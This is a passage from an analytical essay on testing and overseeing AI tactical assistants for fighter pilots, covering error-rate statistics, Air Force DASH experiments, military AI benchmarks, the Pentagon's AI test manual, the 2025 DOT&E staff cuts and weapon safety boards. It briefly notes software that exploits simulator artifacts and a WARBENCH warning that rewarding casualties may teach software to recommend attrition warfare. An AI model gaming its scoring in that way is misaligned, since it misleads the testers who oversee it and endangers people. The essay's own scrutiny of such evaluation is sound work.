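The calculation also assumes independent trials, which real test programmes rarely achieve. Testers tend to write a limited number of scenarios and vary the speeds and angles. If the assistant handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the others, so each extra version adds little. A standard correction for groups of *m* related trials with a correlation of *ρ* is

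effective number of trials = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

If testers run 100 scenarios with 30 variants each, and results for variants of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 194 independent ones. Even with no errors, they support only an error rate below about 1.5%, which is fifteen times the target. Testers also can't estimate the correlation from an error-free run, because there are no failures to compare.

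Developers can run a large number of tests in simulation, but those tests only show the error rate in the simulator. *DroneShield-AI* (2026), which describes a system for detecting hostile drones, gives an unusually frank example. Its software had to tell behaviours such as deliveries, reconnaissance and attacks apart on simulated flights. A trivial method using eight simple statistics could do this with up to 100% accuracy over a whole flight, so the simulator had evidently made the behaviours much too easy to distinguish. When the developers changed the layout of the site, accuracy fell to 69% with the original inputs but was 90% with a redesigned set.

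Tests on real recordings can also mislead. The same system's acoustic detector scored 98% on recorded sounds, but software using four simple statistics scored 93%, because the drone and background sounds came from different collections that it could partly tell apart.

Testers can supplement scarce flight data with evidence that is cheaper to collect. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a study for the Pentagon's operational test office, describes Bayesian methods for pooling results from contractor, development, live-fire and operational tests. As a simple illustration, if testers count each simulated trial as a tenth of a real one, 20,000 failure-free simulated trials would replace 2,000 of 3,000 flown trials, leaving 1,000 to fly. This is sound only if a tenth is the right weight,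 which testers can't establish from the simulator.

An adapting enemy weakens the inference most, because the arithmetic depends on future contacts being random draws from the same population as the test. If the assistant fails on one approach pattern in 1,000 and the enemy finds out which, the enemy can fly that pattern every time.

*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) shows how a sensible rule can leave such an opening. Its method for detecting attack boats disguised as civilian craft flags a vessel that moves too fast for its apparent type. The designers set a separate speed limit for each type so that each would produce about 5% false alarms. Recreational craft trigger the check at 21.9 knots and passenger ferries at 29.8, so an attack boat disguised as a ferry can go almost 8 knots faster than one disguised as a recreational craft before this check catches it. The designers used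 no attack tracks to set the limits, so the 5% covers only honest vessels and doesn't measure how often the check would catch an attacker.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run the best-known public comparisons of AI and human tactical plans in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. The participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft from a ground station or a command aircraft instead of flying them, but the software gives the same kinds of advice as a pilot's tactical assistant, such as what to do about an object and which weapon to use.

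Each DASH lasts two weeks and focuses on one decision. The Air Force's model of command and control includes more than 50 such decisions, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*. Battle managers first work through a scenario with their usual tools to set a baseline. Software teams watch them, write a tool, and try it on similar scenarios with feedback from the battle managers, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes.

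DASH 1, an Air Force sprint held in April 2025, tested decisions about which actions against an object were possible, permissible and desirable. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force public affairs account, reports that battle managers with the new software decided seven times faster on average and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the effort, described machine errors as "on par with human error". If that means the error rates were equal, the software also produced three times as many invalid solutions. The battle managers did the unaided scenario first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

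The task in DASH 2, that summer, was to choose the best weapon to use against an already identified target. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy again on par with humans, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). In one case only 70% of the recommendations were valid, which would mean 1,800 invalid ones in a batch of 6,000. The Air Force said a single adjustment would have raised the valid share above 90%.

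Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more guarded. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in 16 minutes, but not all of the software's plans were completely viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when the seeker might not detect the target.

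Whether that was bad advice depends on what "correct" means. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the experiments, told DefenseScoop that some wrong answers arose because the Air Force hadn't given the software any weather data. If that was the cause here, the software may have made the best choice given its data, even though the weapon would still have missed. A human planner would have checked the weather or asked about it.

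At DASH 3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel planned operations that combined air, space, cyber and other forces. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best tool's plans were 97% "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% for the humans' plans. The tools took less than a minute, while humans took about 19 minutes.

The 49-point gap is too large to dismiss, but the comparison favoured the software in several ways. It compared the best tool with typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the humans under stress. Participants had about 20 pages to learn beforehand, and many forgot or misremembered the details.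 Meanwhile, the company behind the 97% tool reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written material so that its software could process it. People also had to add the effects of weather by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include them.

Some of this advantage is fair. Software can recall 20 pages better than a tired officer, and a real war will also contain unfamiliar problems. But data on the enemy's behaviour won't arrive already formatted in clean spreadsheets. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who began as a sceptic, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and said that this had increased her trust in the system. Such trust is reasonable for a planner with time to fix the other 20%, but less so for a pilot with seconds to decide.

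*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reported that a larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH, linked tools for all three decisions into one chain. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the whole chain is right about 91% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, the chain is right about 73% of the time. A later tool might catch an earlier mistake, or it might treat the mistaken output as correct.

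The published accounts of MASH give speeds but no validity rate. One captain said the team could complete five or six tasks in the time one had taken before, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). The latest DASH moved on to problems that Ohlund described as having "no perfect answer", according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which also gives no validity figure. Such problems are more realistic but much harder to mark.

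### Scores for air-combat and planning advice

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a threat assessment program that tracks how an object moves, classifies the object as one of eight types, and then labels it hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. The program got the type right 88% of the time and the intent right 93% of the time. The best single classifier got the type right 81% of the time, so combining several classifiers and accumulating evidence over time helped.

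All the data were synthetic, with 500 tracks for each type, so airliners were as common as air-to-air missiles. Bombers and airliners were hard to tell apart, partly because the simulation gave both the same range of speeds, 75 to 105 metres per second. Real airliners cruise at more than twice that speed. The program could therefore answer "bomber or airliner", and when the researchers scored whole tracks, they counted this as correct for either type. This is a reasonable way to express uncertainty, but a pilot deciding whether to shoot would want to know which type the aircraft was.

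The 93% for intent deserves even more caution. When generating the tracks, the researchers treated an object as attacking if it pointed at the fighter and was getting closer. The program's rules check for almost the same geometry, so it was scored against a definition much like its own. A friendly aircraft flying home past the fighter would also point at it and get closer. None of the eight types has a nationality, so the score doesn't measure how the program would treat the friend with the failed transponder.

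Dantas (2026), in *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, had three Brazilian fighter pilots rate three language models' answers to five questions about air combat. The models averaged between 4.00 and 4.40 out of 5. The questions, such as what advantage two fighters have over one, came from one chapter of a published manual. Every pilot gave every model a 3 on the question about the weaknesses of an older formation, probably because the search step had supplied the wrong passages. Dantas calls the results exploratory, and they show that the system can explain a textbook, which is useful in training but quite different from assessing a live contact.

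Fluency can also raise expert ratings of this kind. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models as air traffic controllers. Showing them an example conversation made eight of the nine sound more like controllers but didn't improve their decisions.

The most thorough scoring so far concerns staff planning rather than cockpit advice. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve incomplete and sometimes contradictory documents. Experts wrote 1,257 specific points to check, and the best model got 62% of them right. Across the main group of sixteen models, the success rate was 58% for required points that a document stated outright and 33% for those the model had to infer.

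About 60% of the failures were omissions, which a reader is unlikely to notice because there is no wrong sentence to spot. The models also made three to five outright mistakes per plan, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. A tactical assistant that turned "probably hostile" into "hostile" would make the same mistake. No human planners took the test, so the scores don't show whether they would have done better.

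Another benchmark, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026), put 519 questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics to 21 commercial models and found what it calls critical gaps. A model could pass such a test and still misidentify an aircraft, because knowing the rule against attacking friendly aircraft doesn't help it recognise them. *WARBENCH* (2026) criticises the more common practice of scoring military AI by tactical success. If developers reward enemy casualties or captured territory, the software may learn to recommend wars of attrition with heavy losses. This is the problem of the firing threshold on a larger scale, since somebody has to decide how to weigh the losses before anyone can call a plan the best one.

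Expert judgment doesn't fully settle whether tactical advice is right. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had four trained military planners independently mark the same 190 points in the models' plans. The planners' agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They split two against two on 26 of the points, which left no majority view to mark the software against.

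## What do operational testers judge, and what do they leave out?

Operational testers come closer than any other official body to judging advice quality, meaning how often and how badly a tactical assistant's threat assessments and engagement recommendations are wrong in the conditions of use. They give a finished system to the people who will use it, stage a realistic fight, and report whether those people can do their mission with it. An assistant that kept labelling friendly forces as hostile could fail such a test even if the aircraft was airworthy. But the result depends on which contacts the testers include in the fight, and the testers can mostly only advise on whether to field the system.

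### Who tests, and who can stop a system

US testing begins with developmental testers, who work with the programme and its contractors and check the system against its specification. For a tactical assistant, that might mean feeding it recorded radar tracks in a laboratory. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering approves the developmental test strategy for the largest programmes under oversight, but for the others only advises the official who makes the acquisition decision.

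Each service also has an operational test agency, such as the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires these agencies to have trained operators test equipment representative of what units will receive. The tests must cover the relevant threats and surroundings, including extreme conditions, enemy jamming and interference from friendly forces. This testing is much closer to a tactical assistant's real work than anything in an airworthiness assessment.

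The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which also refers to the Director's office), is appointed by the President, confirmed by the Senate and sits above the agencies. DOT&E chooses which programmes to oversee, reviews their testing and reports on it independently. Under section 4171 of Title 10, the part of US law that governs the armed forces, a major programme can't start operational testing until DOT&E has approved the plan, or go beyond low-rate production until DOT&E has reported on the results.

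The report doesn't have to be favourable, though. An acquisition official makes the production decision and must consider DOT&E's findings, but may go ahead despite them.

Low-rate production can include hundreds of aircraft. Lockheed Martin had built 563 F-35s by September 2020, three years before the fighter finished its initial operational tests. DOT&E reported on those tests in February 2024, and the acquisition under secretary approved full-rate production in March. By then production had been running for nearly thirteen years, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, DOT&E's review of the programme for fiscal 2024.

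DOT&E also has trouble getting programmes to do tests it has asked for. In October 2023 it directed the F-35's testers to keep measuring how visible the aircraft is to radar in flight. Two years later, DOT&E's fiscal 2025 review, *F-35 Lightning II*, recorded that nobody had taken any new measurements.

Test teams can at least stop their own tests. In February 2024 the F-35 test team, which now includes British and Australian testers, halted its work on software version 30R08 because of serious faults and poor stability. The programme had planned to release that version in March 2023 and still hadn't done so by the end of September 2025.

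The services, as buyers, can also refuse equipment. For about a year they turned away new F-35s because the software didn't work properly on the aircraft's upgraded computers. In July 2024 they began accepting the aircraft for pilot training, with some combat functions switched off. By September 2025 the manufacturer had delivered 158 F-35s with the new computers, but testers had not completed a dedicated operational test of any of them.

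### An exam the developer hasn't seen

*DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets out the Pentagon's procedures for operational testing of AI. Its definition of AI includes systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", so the manual covers software that only advises a pilot.

The manual's best idea is to keep some test data away from the developer. The developer trains the software on one set of examples, tunes it on another, and shares a third with the testers so that both sides measure the same thing. The testers also keep an independent set, which has no examples in common with the other three and which the developer never receives.

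This guards against luck as well as cheating. Suppose a company tries 50 versions of an assistant on the same 200 friendly contacts and keeps the version with the best score. If every version really mislabels 2% of friends, each will typically make about four mistakes. But if the versions make their mistakes independently, there is about a 59% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. The company would pick that version in good faith, and on 200 fresh contacts the assistant would typically make about four mistakes.

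The independent set must represent real operations, allow for spurious inputs, and contain examples unlike anything in the training data. A friendly aircraft with a failed transponder would fit well, but the manual doesn't mention that case, so it gets into the set only if a tester thinks of it. The programme manager, who has a lot to lose from a bad result, helps to appoint the "trusted agent" who looks after the test data. This is a slight concern, although the test organisations share in the appointment.

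Testers' plans must include accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of "hostile" labels that are right, and recall is the share of hostile contacts that the assistant catches. In the earlier example with 50 hostile contacts per 1,000, accuracy was nearly 98% but precision was only 71%. Requiring all three measures prevents a developer from reporting only accuracy and leaving out that about 29% of the "hostile" labels were wrong.

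Precision still depends on the mix of contacts. As a partial remedy, the manual also suggests measuring how closely the test data match the real operating environment.

The pass mark comes from the programme's own requirements, not from the manual. If those requirements don't specify how often a "hostile" label must be right, testers can report a precision of 71% but have no agreed threshold to judge it against.

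### Testing the pilot and the assistant together

Testers must also evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it performs outside its expected range, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent a bad outcome.

The manual doesn't specify the exact method. A tester might pause a simulated mission and ask the pilot what label the assistant will give the next contact, or insert a wrong label and time how long the pilot takes to question it.

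The harm depends on how many of the assistant's errors pilots catch, as well as how many it makes. Suppose one assistant makes 20 wrong "hostile" calls and pilots catch 18 of them, while another makes only five but pilots catch none. The second assistant would have higher precision but cause more wrong shots.

### Watching it after release

The manual extends testing into the system's working life. Programme managers must set criteria for when a fielded system needs another operational test. The test organisations must support monitoring, which may include automatic alerts and ways to disengage the AI or return to an earlier version. They must also make it possible to detect data drift, a change in the inputs the software receives, promptly.

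Drift is sensible to monitor because engineers can measure it without knowing who the contacts really were. If an unfamiliar type of radar signal made up 3% of the test data and makes up 12% of this week's recordings, engineers can see the increase from the recordings alone, but they can't tell whether the assistant labels those signals correctly. The manual also doesn't name anyone who must switch the assistant off when an alert sounds.

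Frequent updates make matters worse. The Department of Defense's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025), which advises developmental testers, warns that rapid configuration changes help make it hard to generalise from particular tests. It recommends involving testers early and supplementing tests with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software has a given property. These proofs could help enforce a crude rule, such as a ban on shooting at aircraft that send valid friendly replies, but nobody can write "hostile" as a formula. A month before releasing this guidebook, the Pentagon issued a separate one on developmental testing of continuously updated software, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

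### The AI that the manual leaves out

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from examples labelled by people, such as radar signals marked with the name of the transmitter. It does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The department promised to update the manual once test procedures for those types had matured.

In reinforcement learning, software learns by acting and receiving a score. Centaur, the agent that Saab flew on the Gripen E, learned air combat this way, by fighting itself in simulation. The withheld exam doesn't transfer well to such an agent. A recorded radar signal stays the same whatever the software outputs, but in a fight every turn changes what the opponent does next. There is no fixed set of correct answers, so it isn't obvious how to calculate a measure like precision for the agent's maneuvers.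 Testers have to supply opponents instead, and the score then depends on which ones they choose. An agent that has only fought copies of itself might do badly against a human with an unusual habit.

Generative AI includes the language models behind assistants that explain tactics or propose plans. The models' answers are open-ended and can vary when someone repeats the question, so testers need experts to grade them. Experts don't always agree, as the trained planners in the *MA-Bench* study showed.

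The excluded systems still need operational testing. DoD Instruction 5000.98 applies to systems in general, so testers must still evaluate the effectiveness of a reinforcement-learning agent that the Pentagon buys through its normal channels. The AI manual's specific duties, such as withholding data, checking whether users can predict the system, and detecting drift, don't apply to it, though testers could adopt them voluntarily. Admitting that it had no mature procedures was honest of the department, and probably better than applying unsuitable ones.

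The manual's scope is harder to apply to an assistant that mixes techniques. Such an assistant might identify contacts with supervised learning, choose manoeuvres with reinforcement learning, and explain its advice with a language model. The manual would then cover the labelling of a contact as hostile but perhaps not the recommendation to shoot. The manual doesn't seem to keep strictly to this scope, since it tells testers to plan for "hallucinations", a fault people mostly associate with generative AI.

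The promised update does not seem to have arrived. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official index of the renamed Department of War, has entries as late as July 2026 and lists the December 2024 manual without any changes. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which appears in the manual and issues guidance on AI testing, became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

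Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Pentagon's strategy, describes plans to give about three million civilian and military staff access to generative AI through a service called GenAI.mil. The Air Force Personnel Center announced on 1 September 2026 that ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on the service. These are desk tools, and office tasks such as drafting email don't need operational testing. But a company that wants to put a language model in a cockpit will find that its customers already use one every day, while operational testers have no AI procedures for evaluating it.

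### Mission data, the nearest precedent

F-35 pilots already depend on mission data files for part of what a tactical assistant would do. These files guide the aircraft sensors' searches and contain the parameters for identifying what they find, including threat and friendly radar signals. A wrong entry could therefore show the pilot a wrong identity, much as a wrong label from an assistant would.

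The US Reprogramming Laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida writes and tests the mission data files for US aircraft. It makes one set for each major region where the F-35 might operate and another for training and operational tests. Britain, Australia and Canada run a shared centre at the same base, according to Lockheed Martin's *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership* (2024). DOT&E classes tests of US mission data as operational testing under its oversight. This sets a precedent for independent testers to check the information an aircraft uses to tell friend from foe, separately from whether the aircraft flies.

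In its report for fiscal 2020, DOT&E found that the laboratory lacked the equipment to test the files under realistic stress. The laboratory feeds artificial radar signals to F-35 hardware. An upgrade in 2019 raised the number of high-quality signal channels on each test line from three to eight, but the programme's own analysis in 2014 had recommended 16 to 20. The shortage matters because radars are hardest to tell apart when many are transmitting at once.

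The programme office had also cut the money for flight-testing new mission data, so the data could be tested only in the laboratory. Updated mission data often arrived after the test period for the software it would run with. The combination of software and data that reached squadrons had therefore received "minimal, if any, testing", and people were discovering significant problems in the field.

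The work has become faster. The laboratory began making files for the F-35's initial operational tests in the summer of 2017, and DOT&E expected a fully verified set to take 12 to 15 months. By 2024 the usual time was three months, and the team finished one file in six weeks for a Marine squadron that had to deploy early, according to NAVAIR (2024), the US Navy's aviation command. The earlier estimate isn't quite comparable with the later times, since it was for a new version of the aircraft's software. Colonel Larry Fenner, who commanded the wing responsible, still wanted the work to go faster, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* (2024).

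AI may remove most of the remaining time. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026) announced Project Overwatch, a flight test in which an AI model on an F-35 identified radar emitters and showed its own identification on the pilot's display. The company described this as the first time a tactical AI model had done so in flight. Afterwards engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes, and loaded it for the next flight. Identifying emitters is the kind of threat assessment a tactical assistant would provide, and because the model learns from labelled signals, it appears to be the supervised learning that the test manual covers. The announcement gives no error rate and mentions no operational testers.

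If the updates really take minutes, it becomes very hard to withhold enough data to test them properly. When a new radar first appears, engineers may have a dozen recordings of it and want all of them for training. If testers insist on keeping four, a perfect score on those four doesn't prove much. For older contacts, though, an automated test before the next flight could run the new model on the entire withheld set and check that it still recognises everything the previous version did. That might also take minutes, and the manual already instructs testers to automate as much as possible.

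### A simulator for wars that haven't happened

Mission data tests show whether the aircraft can recognise signals, but not whether a pilot will make good decisions in a crowded fight. Real test ranges can't reproduce the number and variety of modern radars, missiles and fighters that an F-35 might face, so the Pentagon built the Joint Simulation Environment, where pilots sit in cockpits running real F-35 software and fight simulated enemies.

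The test plan required 64 missions in the simulator, which DOT&E considered the only place to evaluate the aircraft adequately, apart from actual combat against a comparably advanced enemy. The simulator was due by the end of 2017 but was late because of contract delays, then the pandemic, and persistent trouble getting the separate models of aircraft, weapons and threats to work together. The testers flew the missions in September 2023, when 65 of the simulator's deficiencies were still uncorrected, according to DOT&E's report that year.

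In the office's next annual report, the Director credited the simulator with making adequate testing of the F-35 possible (DOT&E). Testers could use the same facility to test a tactical assistant, inserting a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder as often as they liked without endangering anybody.

But testers would first have to show that the simulation was good enough. Engineers validate the simulator against measurements from real flights, and DOT&E warned that without those measurements the simulator could mislead commanders and Congress. The simulation has to be more accurate for an AI assistant, because the assistant may distinguish aircraft by small details of an echo that a human pilot would never notice. If the simulated airliners lack those details, or reproduce them too neatly, the assistant's score will be wrong even if every pilot finds the simulation convincing.

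The simulator also lags behind the aircraft's software. The 30R08 software first flew in December 2021, and the plan is to accredit the matching simulation in fiscal 2027. DOT&E wants a new simulated F-35 for every software release, but the programme plans to fund only two more after the 30R08 version.

### What "effective" means

Operational testers judge a system's operational effectiveness, which is whether typical users can accomplish the mission with it. This is a reasonable way to assess a fighter, but a coarse way to judge the separate kinds of advice that an assistant gives.

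Suppose pilots fly 64 simulated missions and meet 1,000 contacts. They succeed in 58 missions with the assistant and would have succeeded in 45 without it. Three of the contacts are friendly aircraft with failed transponders, and the assistant labels all three hostile. The pilots hold fire on two of them and shoot at the third.

Testers could fairly call this system effective because it helped the pilots a great deal, even though it was wrong all three times it met this type of contact. A careful report would list the errors as a deficiency, but three cases are far too few to establish an error rate, and the overall verdict might not change. The rules also don't specify how many extra successful missions would make up for losing one friendly crew.

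Outsiders can't easily learn how DOT&E handled such questions for the F-35, because its full report is classified and the public summary leaves out the results on effectiveness.

The verdict also applies only to the version tested. DOT&E's main F-35 assessment covered the aircraft in its Block 3F configuration, with a separate annex on later software. In its fiscal 2025 review, the office said it couldn't assess the effectiveness of the 30R08 software because nobody had tested it adequately. That year the testers filed 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six of them in the most serious category, and many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. So even a function that the developers didn't mean to change may need another test.

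The F-35 programme office had complained that DOT&E's review the previous year highlighted shortcomings without giving enough attention to the corrective work, according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Says It Has ‘Eliminated’ More Than 20 ‘Readiness Degraders’*. That may be so, but pilots can't tell from a plan to fix software whether today's version is right about a contact.

### The 2025 cut

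On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop functions that the law didn't require and to shrink its staff. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026 the number had risen to 45.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June. According to the accompanying letter to Congress, the air warfare group, which would most naturally oversee a fighter's tactical assistant, went from 14 posts to 4 and then back up to 6. The list of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of those removed had finished testing, some had been cancelled or merged, and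 DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight.

The list of programmes shrank by about a third, but staff numbers fell faster, so the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from roughly two before the cut to nearly six when staffing was lowest. By January 2026 it was about four.

DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some of them in fields they didn't know well. They believed this raised the risk that weapons would reach the forces with undocumented shortfalls. Military Times (2026) reported that electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. Testers need that expertise to check whether an aircraft identifies radar signals correctly. The reorganisation also eliminated a directorate that dealt with policy and emerging technologies, which probably made it harder to write the missing test procedures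 for generative AI and reinforcement learning.

The auditors found a higher risk of undetected faults. They did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with one.

Hegseth justified the cut partly by its estimated savings of $300 million a year. He also said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of good weapons. In November 2025 he gave a broader justification: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The idea is that late equipment also gets people killed. That argument is serious in the case of tactical software, because the software has to keep up with the enemy's radars.

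There were also good reasons to reform the testing. In a separate review, GAO found that Pentagon-wide test policies for most major weapon spending largely didn't reflect practices such as involving testers early and testing in repeated short rounds. But the F-35's history doesn't suggest that DOT&E's reviewers were the main cause of delay. The F-35's testers spent years waiting for stable software, a finished simulator and suitably equipped aircraft, none of which a smaller oversight office will provide.

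The instruction to drop non-statutory work particularly affected fast programmes. The Pentagon's "middle tier" pathway lets the services prototype and field equipment without many of the usual steps, and DOT&E's legal mandate doesn't explicitly include it. In February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts were on the oversight list. Action officers worried that the services might choose this route to avoid testing. GAO made no formal recommendation but suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight of such programmes.

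The oversight a tactical assistant gets therefore depends largely on how it reaches the aircraft. If the Pentagon added something like Project Overwatch to the F-35's regular software, it would be part of a programme that DOT&E already oversees. A separate assistant on the middle tier might be tested only by its own service, without the Director's office reading the results.

Foreign buyers have also lost a check. US officials used to need an approved waiver to sell other countries major equipment that hadn't finished enough operational testing. DSCA, the agency that manages US arms sales, has removed that requirement and told the organisations handling such sales to communicate the risk instead.

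Amy Henninger became Director on 23 March 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. At the time of her Senate hearing, she favoured more automation and closer integration of developmental and operational testing, as reported in Defense Daily's *DOT&E Nominee Favors DT/OT Integration and Increased Automation*. Automation is probably the only way to test an assistant that changes between flights. Integration would reveal faults earlier and save scarce flying hours. But it could also use up the withheld data, because testers can't use a contact as a surprise once a developer has watched the assistant misjudge it in a joint trial.

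## Do weapon safety boards count a wrong target as an accident?

Weapon safety boards can hold up a weapon's entry into service, which operational testers mostly can't. The US Air Force can't take a new conventional munition into its inventory until its Chief of Safety certifies it, on a board's recommendation. Such a board could in principle demand evidence about a tactical assistant before any pilot used it with live missiles. But it would have a reason to do so only if it counted it as an accident when a working missile killed the wrong crew. The definitions allow that view, although the boards developed to deal with a different danger.

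### Boards that grew out of explosions

In May 1965, bombs exploded among parked aircraft at Bien Hoa, an air base in South Vietnam. The Air Force set up a munitions safety group that September, according to *Non-Nuclear Munitions Safety Board* (2023), the Department of the Air Force instruction that governs the group's successor. The US Navy created its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board after a 1967 fire on the carrier USS Forrestal killed 134 sailors. The fire began when a rocket fired accidentally from a parked fighter.

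In both disasters a weapon went off when nobody wanted it to, so the boards ask how that could happen again. A fuze might arm while the missile is still on its rail, stray radio energy might ignite a rocket motor, or a missile might hit the aircraft that launched it. The Air Force board reviews warheads, motors, fuzes, launchers, guns and the equipment that tests them. It also reviews guidance mechanisms, but the instruction describes these as directing the munition "from the launching platform to safe separation", the point at which it can no longer endanger the launching aircraft.

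In November 2025, a memorandum from the Department of the Air Force (2025) made "inadvertent warhead detonation" a mandatory hazard for every Air Force munition the board reviews. The memorandum was due to lapse within a year, or sooner if the Air Force revised the instruction. Neither the memorandum nor the instruction requires an analysis of friendly fire.

In Britain, the team buying a weapon writes a safety case, which is a structured argument that the weapon is safe for a given use in a given environment. An independent panel of ordnance specialists then reviews it. This format gives a reviewer more freedom to ask difficult questions, because the environment includes crowded airspace. But the panel covers munitions and explosives, so someone would first have to persuade it that an identity label falls within its remit.

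### From hazard list to approval

An Air Force review begins with a description of the weapon and everything it does between storage and target. Engineers list the credible hazards and rate each for severity and likelihood. They explain whether the design removes the hazard, a procedure controls it, or an official has to accept the remaining risk.

To keep a warhead from arming too early, US design rules require a fuze to have at least two independent safety features, such as one lock that opens only under launch acceleration and another that opens only in fast-moving air. If each lock fails once in 1,000 times and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. Engineers support such figures with tests and an analysis of anything that could defeat both locks at once.

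The final design details are due 90 days before the board meets. Members normally get at least 25 days to read the study. Fourteen commands and agencies vote, including the Air Force's operational test centre, while airworthiness engineers attend as advisers. If members don't all agree, the majority decides and dissenters may file a minority report. The board can also recommend withdrawing certification from a weapon whose safety design fails in service.

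The Navy's board has had specialist panels, including one for software, since the late 1980s, according to a briefing to the NDIA, the US defence industry's association. Like the Air Force board, it doesn't make the final decision on risk. A 2005 NDIA briefing shows the programme manager accepting the risks.

The boards jointly review a weapon that two or more services will use, and their software panels may also meet jointly. The Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014) describes the package of evidence that the programme sends to the boards. The package must give the total number of hazards, the risk rating of each and whether anyone has accepted that risk. User representatives must formally agree before an official accepts a serious or high risk.

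This demanding process suits equipment that changes slowly. The Air Force board holds three scheduled meetings a year, whereas engineers on Lockheed Martin's Project Overwatch retrained an F-35's emitter-identification model within minutes. Urgent cases can go faster, and a joint review of an update covers only the parts that changed or that the change affects. But even a joint review by correspondence can take 45 days.

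### Is the assistant part of a weapon?

The Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014) defines a weapon to include the munition and its "firing, launching, and controlling systems, to include safety critical software". The definition excludes parts of the vehicle unrelated to weapons, such as the engine.

A tactical assistant doesn't launch anything, but one could argue that it helps to control the missile because it recommends the target, the moment and the weapon. That argument depends on what "safety critical" means. *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), a conference briefing on the software rules in the Pentagon's system safety standard, applies the term to a function whose failure or incorrect operation "will directly result in a mishap" of catastrophic or critical severity.

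The death of the friendly crew is severe enough, since the standard classes any death as catastrophic. It is more doubtful that the assistant's label led "directly" to the death, because the pilot still had to decide to fire. If the death isn't a mishap at all, the assistant isn't safety-critical, its software falls outside the definition of a weapon, and the boards have no clear reason to examine it.

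### An unintentional death from an intentional shot

MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap as an event that results in "unintentional death", injury, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. In the running example, the pilot meant to fire and to destroy the aircraft on the display, but did not mean to kill allies.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that an act can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta, but not to marry his mother. Likewise, with a single shot, the pilot intentionally killed the people in that aircraft and unintentionally killed a friendly crew. The standard doesn't specify which description to use.

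Its definition of a hazard has the same problem. According to an NDIA briefing on the 2012 revision, a hazard is a condition that could lead to an "unplanned event". Whether that covers a wrong target depends on whether the event is the shot, which was planned, or the death of an allied crew, which wasn't.

I think the better argument is for counting it, and a case from ordinary aviation shows why. -- 

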